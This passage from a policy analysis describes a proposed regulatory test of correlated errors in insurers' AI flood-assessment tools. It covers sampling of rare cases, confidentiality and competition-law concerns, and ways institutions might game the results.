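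The adjustment is approximate. Some files in a group will be harder than others, so part of the remaining correlation may still come from difficulty. The experts and formulas may also share a gap with the tools, for example if they all rely on the same gauge records, and the regulator would then mistake a shared fault for a hard case.

A random sample of 500 files may also miss rare problems. If a flaw affects one file in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains no affected file. The regulator could add extra files from rare situations, such as floods after wildfires, and give them less weight when calculating the overall results.

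### Confidentiality and competition

Each institution would need to send the regulator only 500 yes-or-no answers and the name and version of its base model. It could keep its prompts, documents and pricing formula to itself. The regulator could return each institution's own results and publish only averages. With ten participants, though, only one insurer might use a particular model, and the average for that model would then reveal that insurer's score.

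The files also need protection. Removing names and addresses helps, but someone might still recognise a house from its height, the river and the date of a flood. Artificial files, like the datasets in the FCA's sandbox, would avoid this problem, but the program that creates them also determines which houses flood, so its mistakes would become part of the answer key.

The test should raise fewer concerns under competition law than a direct exchange between rivals, because its questions are about whether a house flooded, not what an insurer would charge to cover it, and the answers go only to the regulator. Insurers should still get legal advice before taking part, since patterns in the results might reveal something about a competitor's underwriting.

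If the regulator told each institution how far its answers were from the group's average, cautious managers might adjust their tools towards that average, making the tools more alike. It would be safer to show each institution where it was wrong and how many of those mistakes others shared.

### How institutions could game the test

An institution might submit answers from a better tool than the one it uses every day, or have staff correct the answers first. The regulator could discourage this by running the tools in a secure environment and checking a sample of the institution's ordinary work. The regulator would also need new files each year, because a later model might learn the answers if the files reached its developer through an online service.

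A subtler way to lower the measured correlation is to add random mistakes. Suppose one institution reverses 5% of its answers at random, while the others change nothing. Its error rate rises from 9.4% to about 13.5%, and the unadjusted correlation between its errors and another institution's falls from 0.39 to 0.30. A regulator that looked only at correlation would count this as an improvement. But the two institutions would still share about 21 failures, because the random changes correct about one shared mistake and create about one new one.

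The regulator should therefore look at each tool's accuracy and the number of shared failures as well as the correlation. It should also not attach penalties or rewards to the first few rounds, because doing so would give institutions more reason to manipulate the results and less reason to volunteer.

A voluntary test would also partly solve the problem of legal authority, because a flood agency could accept an invitation from a regulator that has no power over it. Hong Kong's four financial regulators already run a sandbox together, which shows that supervisors from different sectors can share a testing programme. To run this test, they would need to add public agencies and give at least some participants the same cases.
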